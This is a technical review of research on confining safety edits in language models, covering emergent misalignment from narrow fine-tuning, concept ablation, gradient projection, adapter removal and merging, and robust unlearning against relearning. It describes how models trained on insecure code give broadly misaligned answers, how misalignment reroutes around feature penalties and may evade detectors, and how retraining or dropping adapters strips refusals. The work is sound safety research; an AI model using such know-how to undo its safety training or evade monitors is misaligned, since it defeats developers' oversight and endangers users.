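If the model also receives an exact copy of the spurious feature, and the copy's weight is free, training ends at (0.5, 0, 0.5) with the original spurious weight still frozen. The model then relies on the spurious information as much as it did before the freeze. With nine free copies, the genuine feature would get a weight of only 0.1.

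A wider constraint that projects out the direction (0, 1, 1) would work. The gradient is proportional to (1, 1, 1), so the projection leaves (1, 0, 0) and training ends with all the weight on the genuine feature. But the developer has to know that the two spurious features belong together. Such redundancy may also explain why freezing the neurons most important for safety failed to preserve refusals in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Gradient routing avoids the search for copies because the developer chooses in advance where a behaviour should form.

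New data can remove the shortcut without any constraint. If some training examples reverse the spurious feature and its copy, a perfect fit requires both w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ − w₃ = 1. Gradient descent from zero then ends at (1, 0, 0), however many copies there are. Qi and colleagues' examples similarly break the link between a refusal and a safe opening.

### Why narrow training can have broad effects

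Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow task. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported it in 2025 after training models to write code with hidden security flaws. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the training prompts asked for the same insecure code for educational purposes, so a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

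These experiments teach a harmful skill, so they aren't safety edits. They are useful here because researchers can measure the narrow behaviour separately from the unwanted general behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that the general solution is easier to learn. According to the summary in Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the paper's explanation is that the general solution has a lower loss and is more stable. The two-feature example suggests how this could happen. If the spurious feature is twice as strong, training ends with a weight of 0.2 on the genuine feature and 0.4 on the spurious one, which then supplies 80% of the prediction. The spurious feature alone could fit the data perfectly with a weight of 0.5, whereas the genuine feature alone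 would need a weight of 1. A general tendency towards bad behaviour could act like the stronger feature if the model represents it before fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt looked for such a tendency in Qwen2.5-32B. They subtracted the model's average internal activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones and called the result a persona direction. When they added this direction to the activity of models that hadn't learned the insecure code, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect is small, but it suggests that the direction influences behaviour.

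But the model may have many such directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while the similarity between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment. Trained models also tended to give more harmful answers to test prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's activity, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

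The narrow solution may not always be hard to reach. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early usually avoided emergent misalignment completely while keeping over 90% of task performance. Medical advice was an exception, where misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that results in this area can depend on superficial properties of the data, such as answer length.

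### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to make an unwanted concept unavailable while the model learns. It constrains the model's activations, leaving the choice of trainable weights open:

1. Find directions in the model's internal activity, using either principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder.
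2. Interpret the directions and choose those that represent unwanted concepts. Make them the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix V.
3. During fine-tuning, remove these directions from the activity h on every pass: h ← h − VVᵀh.
4. After training, use the model without this step.

Removing the unwanted direction (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4) for later layers. Increasing the first number can't affect the loss through this point, so no gradient from here pushes it up. This applies to every earlier weight that could produce the concept, including copies that freezing a weight would miss. The model keeps its old representation of the concept and can use it again after training.

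Drake and Eberstadt report that CAFT with PCA reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare CAFT's results with those of their own gradient projections. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent ones, and the percentage of code completions with a vulnerability, since writing vulnerable code is the task the model is meant to learn.

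| Training of a 32B coding model | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 39.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0 | 86.2 |
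| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

CAFT with PCA prevented most of the misalignment and kept 83% of the increase in vulnerable code. Some of the benefit could come from the model learning less of the task. Stopping an ordinary training run at about 85% vulnerable code would test this, and the comparison is especially relevant because early stopping often works on insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version that removes only their persona direction, in the later layers of Qwen2.5-32B. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. Over three training runs, the ranges were 0.8–2.0% and 5.1–10.0%, so the choice of direction clearly mattered. The model still learned to write insecure code (8.0%, against 10.4% with the random direction).

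Subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from the model's activations during full fine-tuning had the opposite effect on bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt found that the share of misaligned answers rose from 19.2% to 28.4% on the 32B model and from 24.2% to 49.7% on a 7B model. Subtracting random directions didn't raise it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the subtraction. For example, if the task requires 1 unit of the persona and the developer subtracts 2 during training, the weights learn to produce 3, and all 3 remain once the subtraction stops.

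They conclude that removing the direction can be counterproductive when the training data is openly harmful. But projection, unlike subtraction, removes the component whatever its size, so the model can't lower the loss by producing more of it. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used CAFT-style projection on bad medical advice with a 1.5B model, misalignment fell from 2.7% to 1.3%.

### When the developer can't name the concept

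CAFT protects only against concepts that someone has identified. If the chosen directions miss the unwanted concept, the model can still learn to use it, as Drake and Eberstadt's random-direction runs show.

GRASP, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, avoids the need for labels by training twice. The first run is an ordinary LoRA fine-tune. For each adapted matrix, GRASP takes the strongest output direction u and input direction v of the resulting update. It then discards the adapter and trains again, removing the corresponding part of each gradient:

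G ← G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

GRASP assumes that the unwanted trait pushes every example's gradient in the same direction, while the real task's gradients spread over many directions. Let s be the average strength of the unwanted part, m the size of the average task gradient, and r the number of directions the task uses. With enough data, the product of the two cosine similarities between the estimated and true directions is at least 1 − 2m/(s√r). For example, if s = 2m and r = 25, the product is at least 0.8. If the task produces the strongest direction, GRASP could remove part of what the developer wanted.

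GRASP reduced misalignment to zero on insecure code, and from 2.7% to 0.5% on bad medical advice with no loss on the intended task. In a less artificial test, training a model on right-leaning Reddit posts about finance raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other topics by 13.7 percentage points, but by only 6.1 points with GRASP. These results are surprisingly good because the constraint forbids only one pairing of an input and an output direction in each matrix, so a model could in principle produce the same output from a different input direction. Something like this may have happened with the labelled direction, where misalignment returned on the second pass.

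*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports clearer evidence of such rerouting. It used a sparse autoencoder to identify 20 features in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and repair misalignment, then added a fine-tuning penalty for moving them in the harmful direction. Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the intended task by about 4%. Penalizing random features gave little or no protection.

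Misalignment gradually returned when training ran for more passes, even under a strong penalty. To test whether later layers were working around the penalty, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after layer 20, but misalignment still returned. It disappeared when they replaced layer 20's activity with the original model's while the trained model wrote its answers. They then searched again and found other features in the same layer that could cause misalignment, and penalizing these as well kept it lower. These features play the same role as the free copy in the two-feature example. Training against any detector of unwanted behaviour carries a related risk, because the model may learn to avoid detection without losing the behaviour.

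Changing the training data can work better than a constraint when the concept has many forms. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods and concluded that mixing in carefully chosen safety examples worked best. A KL penalty also reduced misalignment but prevented the model from learning tasks that required large changes. Drake and Eberstadt used inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompts to present the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. This reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, although the share of insecure code also fell, from about 28% to 10%.

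A model that scores zero for misalignment on general questions may still misbehave in narrower contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained with mixed data or inoculation prompts could still misbehave in contexts that resembled the training data. For example, models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless data misbehaved when asked to answer as a Python string. *ContextLift* (2026) treats the context as a spurious feature and adds examples that pair it with good behaviour. GRASP's perfect score on insecure code comes from eight general questions, so it doesn't rule out this kind of misalignment.

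### Whether a tight constraint can favour shortcuts

A tight constraint may rule out the intended solution but still allow a simpler shortcut. Suppose the intended behaviour needs changes to three weights, each of which removes a third of the loss, while a shortcut removes 60% of the loss by changing one other weight. The shortcut is the best choice if an edit may change only one weight, but the intended solution is better if it may change three, because it removes all of the loss.

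Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found a similar pattern. Over four training runs, 3.41% of answers to general questions were misaligned with rank-32 LoRA, compared with 0.34% with full fine-tuning. In a separate set of runs, the misalignment rate fell as LoRA rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Higher ranks also tended to produce more insecure code. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity for a dedicated solution and uses the existing persona instead, whereas full fine-tuning can learn the narrow skill directly.

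Differences in how much the adapters learned could also explain the result, not just capacity, because the rank-64 adapters reached a lower training loss than the rank-1 adapters. LoRA also fitted the training data better than full fine-tuning, with a final loss of 0.16–0.17 compared with 0.20–0.22, which is odd if the extra freedom of full fine-tuning let it find a better solution. But full fine-tuning still caused almost no misalignment at a learning rate that made the losses equal.

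The evidence that the persona is an easy way to lower the loss is also mixed. Before training, moving the model's activity towards the persona lowered the loss on both insecure code (slope −0.52) and secure code (slope −0.37), so most of the effect wasn't specific to insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the slope on insecure code was almost zero, as the explanation predicts.

The pattern doesn't always hold. One of five LoRA runs on the instruct model produced no extra misalignment, and smaller Qwen models showed little at any rank. Training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment with both methods, in 25.1% of answers with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also found that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause broad misalignment. Low rank therefore doesn't block this shortcut, and whether it makes the shortcut more likely depends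 on the model and the data.

Limiting the size of the update had a different effect from limiting its rank. When Drake and Eberstadt penalized the distance from the original weights during full fine-tuning, misalignment stayed between 0.12% and 1.12%. But the strongest penalty also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, so that run gives little evidence about which solution a tight limit favours.

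A safety edit that trains only a very small adapter may teach the model a general tendency to refuse but not the distinctions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Mou and colleagues found that very small ranks reduced general ability more, which would fit this explanation, though they didn't test the cause. A direct test would lower the rank while keeping the attack success rate constant, and measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous and how often it continues a harmful answer that someone has already begun.

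## Whether confined edits are easier to reverse

Confining a safety edit can make it easier for the developer to remove. It might also make the edit easier for other people to undo, deliberately or by accident, when they train the model further.

### Removing an edit on purpose

A LoRA adapter is the easiest edit to remove if the developer has kept it separate. The layer computes Wx and BAx and adds the results, so the original matrix W never changes, and switching off the adapter restores the old model exactly. The developer can switch the adapter on or off for each request, for example by leaving a refusal adapter on for the public and off for a hospital's pharmacists.

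A rotation's exact inverse is its transpose, so RᵀRW₀ = W₀. Replacing Q with −Q in the Cayley transform gives this inverse. OFTv2's rotations are approximate, so multiplying by the transpose roughly doubles the small error in the neurons' lengths. But OFTv2 doesn't change W₀ during training, so a developer who keeps the rotation separate can recover W₀ by leaving the rotation out.

To reverse a masked edit, the developer needs only the old values of the trained weights. SN-Tune trains about 0.5% of a model's parameters. In a model with eight billion weights, that is 40 million values, which take up 80 megabytes at two bytes each, compared with 16 gigabytes for the whole model.

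OGPSA, which uses gradient projection, can change nearly every weight, so the developer has to keep a full copy of the old model to undo the edit. But a company that trains language models can easily store a copy, so it doesn't need a confined edit just to return to the old version. Confinement is more useful when the developer wants to switch an edit on and off, or to remove it from a model that has since changed in other ways.

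### How merging spoils exact removal

Developers often merge a finished adapter, BA, into the original weights, W. As Zhang et al. note, the merged model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting BA from the merged weights should recover W, but rounding can prevent this.

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1 it can represent multiples of 1/256, and between 1 and 2 only multiples of 1/128. If a weight is 0.99609375 (255/256) and the adapter adds 0.006, the sum is 1.00209375, which bfloat16 stores as 1.0. Subtracting 0.006 then gives 0.994, which it stores as 0.9921875 (254/256), one step below the original weight.

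Most weights are much smaller than 1, but the steps between representable values shrink roughly in proportion, so the same rounding error can occur at any size. Updates much smaller than a step are lost entirely. For example, adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.99609375 leaves it unchanged, so the merged model never contains that part of the edit.

These errors are usually under 1% of a weight, unless the original weight was tiny, and they probably change the model's behaviour very little. They could matter more after many rounds of merging and removal. Keeping an unmerged copy of W avoids the problem, and doing the arithmetic and storing the weights in 32 bits nearly eliminates it.

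### Removal after further training

Removing an adapter can't restore the original model if the model has been trained further since, even if the adapter was stored perfectly. Suppose a layer originally outputs 3 for some input, and the safety edit raises this to 4. A new task needs an output of 5, so later training adds 1. If the developer then removes the safety edit, the output is 4, which is neither the original value nor the one the task needs. Later training would have added 2 if the safety edit had never been made.

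Undoing a merged rotation also changes what the model learned later. If later training adds an update T, the weights are RW₀ + T, and multiplying by Rᵀ gives W₀ + RᵀT. Let R be the quarter turn [0 −1; 1 0] and let T = [1 0; 0 0], which makes the first neuron respond more to the first input. Then RᵀT = [0 0; −1 0], so the first neuron responds less to the second input instead. With a masked edit, restoring the old values erases what later training changed in those weights, but leaves any changes it made to other weights to adapt to the edit.

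A developer who expects to remove an adapter could switch it off for part of later training, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. Some gradient-routing methods already do this with their removable parameters.

### Stacking several patches

Separate adapters are added to the base weights, W₀ + S₁ + S₂ + S₃, so a developer can remove any of them in any order. But if the developer trained them one after another, as Mou and colleagues did with their successive patches, the later ones may depend on the earlier ones. Removing S₁ leaves S₂ and S₃ in a model they were never trained with.

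Successive rotations are multiplied together, as in R₃R₂R₁W₀, and in more than two dimensions their order usually matters. To remove the first patch, the developer has to undo all three in reverse order and then reapply the second and third. Together, the rotations can also turn the weights further than any single patch did.

To test this, *Orthogonal Model Merging* (Yang, Shi and Liu, ICML 2026) trained five copies of Llama-3.1-8B with OFT, one each on science, commonsense, social knowledge, programming and maths, then combined their rotations in several ways. The table gives the score on competition maths and the average over all five subjects.

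| Model | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.80 | 32.83 |
| Five separate models | 19.00 | 44.71 |
| Rotations multiplied in sequence | 8.60 | 40.76 |
| Average of the Q matrices | 22.00 | 41.01 |
| OrthoMerge | 24.60 | 46.25 |

Multiplying the rotations kept much of the average gain but halved the original model's maths score, which Yang and colleagues attribute to excessive rotation. Their method, OrthoMerge, converts each rotation back to its skew-symmetric matrix Q, averages these matrices, and rescales the result:

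Q_merged = c × (1/N) Σ Qᵢ, where c = Σ‖Qᵢ‖ / ‖Σ Qᵢ‖

The factor c prevents conflicting rotations from cancelling out. In two dimensions, where each Q has one free number, averaging rotations of 0.09 and −0.05 gives 0.02. Here c = 0.14/0.04 = 3.5, so the merged value is 0.07, the average strength of the two rotations. *CORAM* (2026) reports further improvements over OrthoMerge on four sets of tests.

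OrthoMerge makes a single patch harder to remove because the scaling factor c depends on all the patches. In the example, removing the second patch should leave 0.09, but subtracting its half-share of the average (−0.025) from the merged value of 0.07 gives 0.095. To remove a patch correctly, the developer has to keep every patch's Q and merge the remaining ones again.

Merging can also weaken a safety edit unintentionally. Yang and colleagues merged a safety-trained version of Llama-3.2-3B with four versions trained for other purposes. The safety-trained model scored 80.46 on a set of safety tests, compared with 31.41 for the original model. The best merged model scored 50.87, keeping about 40% of the safety gain. Its merging method included a rotation step, and without that step the score was 49.82.

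### Does concentration make an edit fragile?

If a model's refusals depend on a few components, damaging those components could disable the refusals. Wei and colleagues disabled refusals by removing six directions from each of a model's matrices. A safety edit confined to a rank-1 adapter or a mask over a few neurons might create an equally small target.

Training only a small region of a model doesn't necessarily produce a concentrated mechanism, because a change in one early layer can affect every layer after it. The training objective also seems to matter, since supervised and preference training on the same data can leave a model relying on different components to refuse requests. Even full fine-tuning can therefore produce a concentrated mechanism.

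An edit spread over many weights may survive the deletion of a few of them but still disappear after brief retraining. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety, fine-tuning still removed the refusals by changing other weights. The best evidence on retraining comes from unlearning, where researchers remove dangerous knowledge from a model and then test how much of it returns.

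### Removal that leaves general ability alone

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that the unlearning runs that removed the most knowledge for a given amount of disruption also best withstood retraining. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security. In each of 50 runs, they recorded how far accuracy had fallen by the time the loss on harmless text from the same fields had risen by 0.1%. They then continued the unlearning before retraining each model on related facts.

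Retraining could recover most of the accuracy the model lost after the 0.1% mark, but none of what it had lost before then.

Sondej and Yang explain that ordinary unlearning is easy to reverse because it damages general representations instead of the dangerous fact itself. A model can become less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris by forgetting what "capital" means. In a small Llama model, unlearning this fact also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. Retraining on other facts repairs the general representation, which also restores the dangerous fact.

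The 50 runs don't prove that disruption is the cause. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held. The careful stage also always came first, so the pattern might instead arise because retraining most easily undoes the most recent changes.

Their method, CIR, confines the update so that general representations stay intact. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product gaᵀ, where a is the input to the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. CIR works in four steps:

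1. Collect a and g for every token in the text to be unlearned.
2. Find the average and the main directions of each collection. Sondej and Yang use 24 directions for the inputs and 36 for the gradients.
3. Remove these common directions from each a and g, then multiply what remains to get the update.
4. Recompute the directions after every pass over the data.

Suppose a = (3, 1), g = (2, 1), and the common direction for both is (1, 0). The ordinary gradient is [6 2; 3 1], and CIR reduces it to [0 0; 0 1]. Most of the gradient disappears, but Sondej and Yang rescale every update to a fixed size, so training doesn't stall.

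This resembles null-space projection on both sides of the matrix, except that the protected directions come from the dangerous text itself. Sondej and Yang assume that whatever its sentences share is too general to be dangerous. They also found that masking whole rows and columns of the update worked much better than masking single weights. In the Paris example, it reduced the damage to other facts from 33% of the intended effect to 5%.

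Sondej and Yang report that on Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reduced accuracy, measured after retraining, over 30 times as much as the best competing method, while disrupting general text a thirtieth as much. The first ratio is large partly because retraining almost erased the competing methods' reductions. At CIR's disruption limit of 0.1%, those methods lowered accuracy by at most one point even before retraining, so Sondej and Yang raised their limit to 3%.

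These results may not apply to refusals. Sondej and Yang point out that their assumption suits facts, which appear in few texts, but that tendencies such as deception may use representations that are common across texts. Refusal probably uses such representations too, so removing the common directions could remove most of what refusal training relies on.

### Why some directions recover slowly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured which changes retraining reverses. They found the main directions of a layer's activity on the dangerous text and calculated a recovery ratio for each:

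recovery = (value after unlearning − value after retraining) / (value after unlearning − original value)

If unlearning moves the activity along a direction from 10 to 2 and retraining brings it back to 9, retraining has reversed (2 − 9)/(2 − 10), or 88%, of the change. Unlearning mostly changed the few strongest directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Weaker directions recovered much less.

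Their curvature analysis of CIR suggests why. If λ measures how strongly the retraining loss responds to a direction in the weights, then after T gradient steps of size η the remaining share of a change is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ

where T is an exponent. With ηλ = 0.2, only about 1% of the change remains after 20 steps. If λ is a hundred times smaller, 96% remains. Retraining hardly touches a direction that its own text rarely uses. The formula assumes that λ stays fixed and treats each layer separately, so it describes real training only roughly.

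The same reasoning suggests that a null-space edit could survive harmless fine-tuning better than an unconstrained one. Suppose ordinary text produces only the input (1, 0), so the projector restricts the edit to the second column, as in [0 3; 0 4]. Later training on ordinary text produces zero gradient in that column, so plain gradient steps leave the edit unchanged. But training on harmful text that produces the input (0, 1) can still reverse the edit, and changes in other layers can still bypass it.

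Xiao and colleagues propose minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the strongest directions from the model's activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested MCU on Llama-3.1-8B with and without CIR. The table shows accuracy on the dangerous questions, where guessing gives about 25%, and MMLU scores from the computer-security runs. All runs use Sondej and Yang's unlearning loss. SAM is an existing technique that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect.

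| Method | Security: after unlearning | Security: after retraining | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| Plain unlearning | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| CIR and SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 65.3 |
| CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.7 |

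CIR made the largest difference and prevented nearly all of the damage to general ability. MCU did little alone but helped when combined with CIR. SAM worked better than MCU on computer security but worse on biology, so it isn't clear which is the better addition.

The choice of directions mattered. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions instead of the strongest ones, accuracy on computer security recovered to 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone and higher than the 31.6% with MCU.

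A low-rank edit can be as easy to reverse as an unconstrained one, at least for unlearning. With LoRA adapters of ranks 8 to 64, unlearning still mostly changed the strongest directions, and retraining still reversed those changes the most.

### Distillation into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, instead achieved durable removal by changing every weight. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained two student models, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages.

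Both students learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues retrained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the student with random starting weights, which was about as slow as the English-only model. The researchers found the same difference with arithmetic, where the students were meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

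Two edited models can behave almost identically and still differ greatly in how easily retraining reverses the edit. The difference comes from what remains in the weights, so testing the models' answers can't reveal it.

Developers won't have a model that never saw the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the ability, then trained a fresh student to imitate the unlearned model. The student again resisted retraining better than the unlearned model, though how much better depended on the unlearning method.

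Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. Higher values of α made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the student. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute.

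Results on an existing model were less impressive. Lee and colleagues shrank every weight of Gemma-2-2B by a quarter (α = 0.25, β = 0) and trained it to copy its unlearned version. The dangerous knowledge returned more slowly, but the MMLU score fell by almost 5% on average, and other methods achieved a similar tradeoff. They suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

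CIR and distillation both leave less of the unwanted ability in the weights, although they seem to support opposite conclusions about confinement. CIR changes what is specific to the dangerous facts, and distillation trains a new student model that doesn't inherit the old weights. Refusal training, by contrast, usually leaves the dangerous knowledge in place and teaches the model not to use it, so a refusal edit is likely to be reversible however few or many weights it changes.

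### Constraining later training instead

A developer can also protect a safety edit by constraining later training. GuardSpace, the null-space method by Zhang et al. (ICLR 2026), does this with a projector like NSPO's but with the roles reversed, so that training on ordinary tasks can change the model but not its responses to harmful requests.

1. Run the safe model on harmful prompts, record the inputs X to each weight matrix W, and compute C = XXᵀ.
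2. Take the singular value decomposition of WC. The components with the largest singular values matter most for the model's responses to these prompts, so freeze them.
3. Start a LoRA adapter BA from the 128 components with the smallest singular values.
4. Build a projector P from the directions that the harmful prompts don't use, so that PX = 0.
5. Compute the layer's output as (W′ + BAP)x, where W′ = W − BAP uses the adapter's starting values and stays frozen. Train only A and B on the new task.

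As with NB-LoRA, the layer's outputs on the recorded prompts stay the same whatever values A and B take. In practice, the projector would probably need a cut-off, as NSPO's does.

Zhang et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three tasks, with some harmful examples mixed in. The average share of unsafe answers was 2.4% before fine-tuning, 40.5% after ordinary LoRA training and 2.4% with GuardSpace. Average task accuracy was slightly higher with GuardSpace, at 69.8% compared with 67.5%.

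Most of the reduction in unsafe answers came from the projector. On maths problems, removing it raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.6% to 52.0%, while replacing the special starting values with ordinary ones raised it only to 5.2%. The projector also required enough harmful prompts. The share of unsafe answers was 24.8% with 120 prompts and roughly 4% to 6% with more than about 220.

GuardSpace works only if the person training the model uses it. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers can require the projector, but not once it has released the weights. The method therefore mainly protects against accidents and against misuse of a service the company controls.

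### Does the protection hold under other settings?

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such results depend on the experimental set-up. It studied SafeLoRA, an older method that projects a finished LoRA update onto directions taken from the difference between a model's aligned and unaligned versions. SafeLoRA applies the projection only where the update differs too much from its projected version.

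They trained four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data with four LoRA configurations, and chose settings by accuracy on the new task, as a developer normally would. The table shows some results for the most accurate version of each method. "Harmful" is the percentage of replies to 1,840 unsafe requests that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe.

| Model and task | Harmful before | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: harmful |
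|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, science | 9.39 | 55.40 | 10.76 | 47.40 | 8.27 |
| Llama-8B, maths | 5.11 | 68.46 | 6.93 | 67.78 | 3.18 |
| Llama-8B, science | 5.11 | 74.07 | 3.62 | 69.93 | 6.72 |
| Qwen-4B, maths | 27.01 | 72.78 | 8.46 | 79.08 | 6.94 |
| Qwen-8B, maths | 6.80 | 76.80 | 7.03 | 81.58 | 5.86 |
| Qwen-8B, science | 6.80 | 77.73 | 5.71 | 75.93 | 9.74 |

SafeLoRA improved both safety and accuracy for the Qwen models on maths, but made both worse for the two larger models on science. Ordinary LoRA training also did less harm than the literature on fragile safety might suggest, raising the harmful share by less than two points in three of these cases and lowering it in the other three. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often worsened in the first one or two passes over the data and then recovered.

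Some apparent losses of safety were measurement errors. Models trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often gave equally short and meaningless replies to harmful requests. Llama Guard flagged many of these as unsafe, though they contained nothing harmful. Different safety benchmarks could also lead to opposite conclusions. After maths training, Llama-8B looked safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another.

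These experiments give reason for caution about GuardSpace's results, although they didn't test it. Two of Zhang et al.'s three tasks, sentiment and news classification, also call for very short answers, and Zhang et al. also use an automatic classifier to score safety. The maths result is less likely to be affected by this problem, and the large effect of removing the projector is hard to explain as measurement error. But the benefit was much smaller when the maths data was entirely harmless, with 2.8% of answers unsafe under GuardSpace and 8.8% under ordinary LoRA.

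### Having one kind of reversal without the other

A developer can sometimes keep the ability to undo an edit without giving it to anyone else. To undo an edit, the developer mainly needs a record of it, such as the old weights or a separate adapter. How well the edit resists retraining depends instead on what the edited weights still contain. A company could therefore remove dangerous knowledge with CIR or distillation, release only the edited model and keep the original private.

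A separate adapter is enough for a model that runs only on the company's servers. The company can switch it off at any time, while users never have access to the weights. If the company offers fine-tuning, a projector can protect refusals. But if the company publishes the base model and its safety adapter as separate files, anyone can leave out the adapter. Merging the two doesn't help if the base model is already public, as it is for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in these experiments.

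Refusals in openly released models are the hardest case. The developer can still restore a saved copy, but none of these experiments shows that confining a refusal edit makes it withstand determined retraining by someone who has the weights.
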